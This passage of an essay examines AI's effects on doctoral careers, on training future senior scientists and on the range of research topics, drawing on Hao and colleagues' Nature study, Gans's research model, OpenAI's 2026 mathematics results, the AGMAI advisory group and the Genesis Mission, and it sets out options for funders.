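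If Patel is right, AI will overtake the student's supervisor about halfway through the doctorate. Even on the slower forecast, with full automation in 2040, the student will be 36, with eight years of work since graduating and almost 30 left before the usual retirement age. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, which would be in the student's second year.

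A doctoral student gives up income now in return for more income later, and the later income is less certain. Suppose the student receives $40,000 a year and could earn $90,000 in a job. Over five years, they give up $250,000. If the doctorate then adds $30,000 a year to their salary, they break even after a little over eight years, late in 2040. On Patel's forecast, they would probably never break even. But AI might also have taken the $90,000 job, in which case the student gave up less than $250,000.

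The forecasts also affect which skills are worth acquiring:

| Skill | If AI matches all experts by 2030 | If full automation comes in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving, coding and analysing data unaided | Worth little to employers by graduation, but still the way to understand results | Worth less each year, but needed for checking AI's work |
| Directing AI agents and catching their mistakes | Useful during the doctorate, perhaps not after it | Useful for much of the 2030s |
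| Experiments, fieldwork and care of patients | Useful until robots catch up, which may take longer | Useful for most of the 2030s |
| Teaching and explaining | Useful where people prefer a human teacher | Useful, with AI's help |
| Earning the trust of patients, communities and data owners | Useful as long as they want a person to answer to them, but in few posts | The same |

According to the table, a student is better placed with a solid grounding in one field and work that involves patients, field sites or other people. Etingof and Gerovitch similarly advise young mathematicians to build skills useful in many futures instead of organising their lives around AI forecasts. The student can also keep the option of leaving early by choosing a programme that awards a master's degree after two years. By autumn 2029 it should be much clearer whether events are following Patel's timetable.

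Because forecasts differ so widely, the safest reason to begin a doctorate is that the five years would be worthwhile in themselves, as they would be for a student with secure funding and a question they want to understand. A student who would do a doctorate only for the job afterwards is taking a much bigger risk than students took ten years ago.

### Where senior judgement would come from

Scientists usually learn judgement by doing junior work. They clean data, repeat failed experiments and find out which ideas that seemed promising don't work. If AI does that work, a laboratory saves money immediately but may later have nobody trained to replace its senior scientists.

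The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 3,000 senior scientists who each serve 30 years, so it needs 100 new ones a year. If one doctoral student in five eventually reaches a senior post, the field must admit 500 students a year. If it admits only 300 a year from 2027, and students take 12 years to reach a senior post, the shortage would begin in 2039. The number of senior scientists would then fall by 40 a year, leaving the field 400 short by 2049.

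On either forecast, AI might do most of the senior work before the gap became serious. But a median of 2040 means an even chance that full automation comes later, and a field can't produce experienced people on demand. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematical expertise to a fire service, which society keeps ready for emergencies, and add that experts stay capable only through constant practice. People would still need enough expertise to question AI and understand what it finds, though far fewer than 3,000 people might be enough.

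Each laboratory has a reason to leave training to others, because a professor who trains a student for five years pays the cost and another employer often gets the benefit. American funding makes this worse, because the same federal grants pay for research and for the students who carry it out. When AI can do the research for less, a professor under pressure for results will spend the grant on AI. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to accept mentoring time and trainees' development as legitimate costs and outcomes of a grant. Paying students through their own fellowships would go further, since the professor would not have to choose between a student and an AI agent.

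AI could also help students develop scientific judgement faster. A doctoral student in a laboratory might finish four projects in five years, and so learn four times whether an idea was good. In a computational field, the student could predict the results of 100 proposed experiments, have AI agents run them, and study which predictions were wrong, all in a few months. In slower fields, students could make predictions about finished projects whose results they haven't seen. They would still need to run some projects themselves, because predicting results doesn't teach them to notice when an experiment is going wrong. A programme could test the exercise by giving it to half its students and comparing the two groups' predictions about new projects a year later.

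## Funding research and keeping its range wide

Funders influence which questions scientists study by deciding what to pay for. AI also influences which questions they study, because scientists with a powerful tool look for questions it can help with. Each scientist may gain from doing so while science as a whole studies a narrower range of questions.

### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. They covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, but left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

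To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on examples from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify every paper by its title and abstract. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. The model scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 would mean it missed no AI papers and wrongly flagged none. It classified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

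Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But teams that used AI averaged about two junior members, compared with nearly three in other teams.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a second model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

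They also found that papers citing the same work cite one another 22% less often when that work used AI. Suppose ten papers cite an original that didn't use AI, and nine of the 45 possible pairs among them are linked by a citation. If the original had used AI, about seven pairs would be linked. Scientists who build on the same AI paper are therefore more likely to work separately, and some may repeat one another's work without knowing it.

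### What the study can't show

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics by 4.63%, but they compared papers that used AI with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. Adding AI papers to a field doesn't remove others, so the field's range shrinks only if scientists write AI papers in place of more unusual ones. AI papers are also still a small share of the literature.

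The study is also observational, so ambitious scientists in well-equipped laboratories may have adopted AI sooner, and they would have published more anyway. The gains remained when the study compared scientists with similar early careers, but this can't remove differences that the data don't record. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

It is also unclear whether AI caused the narrowing. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and was almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. AI may have drawn scientists to those areas, or it may have been more useful to the scientists already there.

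Part of the 4.63% could come from how it was measured. Papers that mention neural networks share some vocabulary, which could bring their points closer together even when their subjects are very different. The classifier also misses papers that use AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Most of the period came before large language models, so the results are weak evidence about agents that propose questions themselves.

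A funder could test directly whether AI tools and training change which topics researchers study. It could offer them to a random half of 400 willing grant holders, then compare the two groups' topics three years later.

Hao and colleagues accept that some narrowing would be useful, because scientists who crowd around a problem check one another's results and reach practical solutions sooner. They worry more about questions where data are unavoidably scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. According to *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about the project, scientists' incentives will probably keep pushing them to improve on existing knowledge unless someone intervenes.

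### How far to go beyond the last result

*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) shows how AI could make research either more or less ambitious. It starts from Carnehl and Schneider's model, in which research questions are points on a line, and adds AI for the people who use research, such as doctors. This AI perfectly answers any question between two known results that are close enough together, but it can't help with questions beyond the last known result.

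Suppose scientists know how a drug works at 10 mg and must decide which higher dose to test next. Each 10 mg is one unit, the model's tolerance for error is 1, and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, a result d units away is worth d − d²/6, because doctors must guess about the doses in between and their guesses get worse as the gap widens. This value peaks at 1.5 when d is 3, so scientists test 40 mg.

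If AI can fill the gap, doctors choose correctly at every dose in between, and the result is worth the full d. If the gap is too wide for AI, the result is worth only what it was before. Scientists therefore compare the widest gap AI can fill with the 1.5 they can get without it:

| Widest gap AI can fill | Value if scientists match it | Best value without AI | Next dose they test |
|---|---|---|---|
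| 10 mg | 1 | 1.5 | 40 mg |
| 20 mg | 2 | 1.5 | 30 mg |
| 40 mg | 4 | 1.5 | 50 mg |

Scientists ignore the weakest AI because limiting their research to what it can handle would mean taking a very small step. With the moderate AI, they test a lower dose than they otherwise would, since being certain about a shorter range is worth more than guessing about a longer one. Only the strongest AI makes them more ambitious. Gans notes that the middle stage may disappear if research is expensive enough.

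The smaller step raises the value of the result from 1.5 to 2, so it is reasonable in itself. But scientists in the model consider only the immediate value. Someone who also counted the later research that a distant result makes possible would keep taking the longer step until AI was more capable. A funder therefore has a reason to reward longer steps while AI is moderately good. Once AI is strong enough, scientists choose the right distance anyway, and Gans would spend the money on making their projects more likely to succeed.

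Gans also recommends occasional "moonshots" up to twice as far from existing results as AI can reach, because one more result halfway then lets AI fill both gaps. The drug example doesn't support this. If AI can fill a 20 mg gap, testing 50 mg and then 30 mg makes every dose from 10 to 50 mg predictable. Testing 30 mg first and then 50 mg makes the same range predictable, and half of it is predictable after the first test.

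Gans has a better argument for exploratory research. If AI shows scientists which questions decision-makers ask most, scientists may concentrate on those and neglect the rest. In another version of the paper, he adds AI that scientists use themselves, and finds that it encourages them to stay in established fields by making work there easier. That version is closer to the study by Hao and colleagues, which examined scientists who used AI in their own research.

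The model does not apply to AI that can answer questions beyond the last known result. Suppose AI could reliably predict the effect of any dose within 30 mg of a tested one. The 10 mg result alone would then cover doses up to 40 mg. Testing 70 mg would extend this to 100 mg without leaving a gap, and would add twice as much as testing 40 mg. Such an AI would lead scientists to test much farther from known results than they would without it.

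If an AI could answer every question without a new experiment, scientists would no longer have a choice about how far from existing work to take their research. Pure mathematics comes closest to this, and the range of its research increasingly depends on which problems the owners of AI systems choose to give them.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. The results came from an internal model that outsiders couldn't use, as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The released results therefore cover about 9% of them.

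Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, not counting the training of the model. Many public funders could afford that, but none could buy access to the model, so OpenAI decided which problems to try.

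Its choices may have done little harm, because the model worked on problems that mathematicians had left open, and its results covered 90 of the 500 that an AI-made ranking lists as most important. But Scientific American reports that AI companies invest in mathematics partly to measure how well their models reason, and that OpenAI timed an earlier proof to coincide with a model's public release. Problems that make good tests or good publicity may therefore get computing time first, and a company could lose interest in mathematics once its models pass the tests.

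Mathematicians had tried to influence the release. OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent and unpaid group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group has nine members and no power over any company's decisions. It received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians before it published its advice, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but followed only some of it:

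| What AGMAI asked AI companies to do | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Said it was important to continue, and that it was working to release the model |
| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published them for ten |
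| Provide formal proofs as far as possible | Provided complete ones for 42% of the problems |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number it had attempted |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, and let independent nonprofits distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without yet saying who would choose them |

A list of the 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve would be especially useful to other funders, who could direct people to those problems. The total alone doesn't show where people are still needed.

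### The Genesis Mission

Governments can also own the computers and set the agenda. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and datasets into a single AI platform for science (White House, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2025). Tech Policy Press lists the order's priorities as computer chips and other microelectronics, quantum information, nuclear energy, critical materials, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 challenges in such areas, according to Converge Digest.

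Several agencies are contributing to the Genesis Mission (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). The mission supported 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The 12 largest of the October awards total $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. The department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

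This agenda is more legitimate than OpenAI's because voters can remove the officials who set it. But 60 days left little time to consult the public. The six priorities also reflect economic and strategic aims more than curiosity, so an ecologist or a historian of disease would find little to apply for.

Whether funding the six areas widens or narrows the range of American research depends partly on whether the money is new or taken from other grants. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Outsiders could check this by comparing the department's grants outside the six areas before and after the order, allowing for changes in its total budget.

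More AI may also fail to speed up the slowest part of research. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth criticises funders for treating AI as something that speeds up research in general, and quotes a comparison to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. A materials programme that already has more promising compounds than its laboratories can make will gain little from more computing.

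### What a funder can do

A funder can't tell AI companies what to work on, but it can pay for research that they and their tools neglect. Each of its options has drawbacks, and it should decide in advance what would count as failure.

**Funders can reserve money for areas with little data.** If AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data, funders can counter this by paying for instruments, fieldwork and measurements where data are scarce. Hao and colleagues likewise want AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data. A single well-placed measurement can help a lot. For example, if AI can predict results between doses 20 mg apart and scientists have results for 10 and 50 mg, one trial at 30 mg makes the whole range predictable.

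Reserving money for data-poor areas produces fewer results at first. If $1 million funds ten papers in a data-rich area and three in a data-poor one, moving $10 million from the first to the second means 70 fewer papers. The reserve is failing if its grant holders are mostly reanalysing old data after five years, or if nobody else has used the data they collected.

**Funders could vary the models and prompts that propose questions.** In the experiment by Li and colleagues, AI models' theories were much more alike than people's, so a funder that relies on one model may see only one kind of question. Funders could, for example, ask one model for questions that no existing dataset can answer and another for results that would contradict a field's main theory.

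Running the models costs little compared with sorting their output. Five models, each given four prompts that ask for 50 questions, produce 1,000 questions. Staff can check how varied these are by counting duplicates. If 80% of the fifth model's questions repeat those of the other four, the funder would do better to ask more people for questions.

**Funders should allocate part of their budgets by lottery.** If reviewers and applicants consult similar AI systems, they may all favour the same proposals. A lottery among proposals that meet a basic standard gives less favoured ones a chance. It also lets funders see how projects they would normally reject turn out.

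Suppose a funder awards 100 grants a year, and 30% of the projects its reviewers favour succeed, compared with 20% of the other sound proposals. Awarding ten of the grants by lottery would mean one fewer success a year on average. The lottery is failing if its winners do worse than the reviewers' choices and are no more varied. Reliably detecting a difference between 20% and 30% takes almost 300 grants of each kind, which would take this funder almost 30 years. Funders could get an answer sooner by pooling their results or by grading projects on a finer scale than success and failure.

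**Explaining AI results should be funded.** AGMAI argues that AI companies should pay for this work, since they release results that nobody understands and leave others to explain them, but that mathematicians should direct it. Public funders could add money, and universities could reward the work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends giving credit for turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics.

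Explaining results costs more than producing them. If each result takes two mathematicians three months to explain, and each mathematician costs $150,000 a year, explaining the whole October release would cost about $28 million, roughly seven times the highest estimate for the computing. Funders therefore have to choose which results to have explained, and some of those results will soon be superseded. One of the October papers proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. About six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave a stronger result, though the earlier paper's methods may still be worth learning.

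The programme is failing if other researchers don't use the explanations, if the people who wrote them can't answer questions about the result, or if companies steer the money to the results that best advertise their models.

**Funders should consult the people affected.** A public agenda gets much of its authority from deliberation, and patients or farmers may know of questions that appear in no dataset. Paying 60 panel members $250 a day for four days costs $60,000, plus travel and staff. That is little for a large programme, so the main drawback is delay. The delay can be short. AGMAI published its survey-based advice eight days after OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company was working with the group, though AGMAI was consulting mathematicians, who already knew the subject.

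The funder can write down its priorities before each consultation and compare them with the final list. If the priorities never change, the consultation is probably for show. The funder should also worry if the same few organisations supply most of the participants every time.

**Funders should support public computing.** Scientists who can't afford enough computing have to choose questions that need less of it, or questions that interest a company willing to lend them some. Gans wants wide access to AI because restrictions would reduce its benefits to science. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, notes that AGMAI also calls for fair access, to keep science from splitting into ranks.

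Computers are expensive and soon out of date. The October release also shows that they aren't enough, because a public supercomputer would not have let anyone outside OpenAI run its model. Funders also need open models, or agreements that let scientists use a company's best model on problems of their own choosing. In return, public agencies can offer access to data and laboratories that AI companies want to use.

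A public computer that sits idle is an obvious sign of failure. A busy one may also be failing if most of its time goes to groups that already had plenty of computing power, or to problems a company would have paid for anyway. The funder can look for the second problem by asking applicants what they would do without the computer, and by checking what rejected applicants did.
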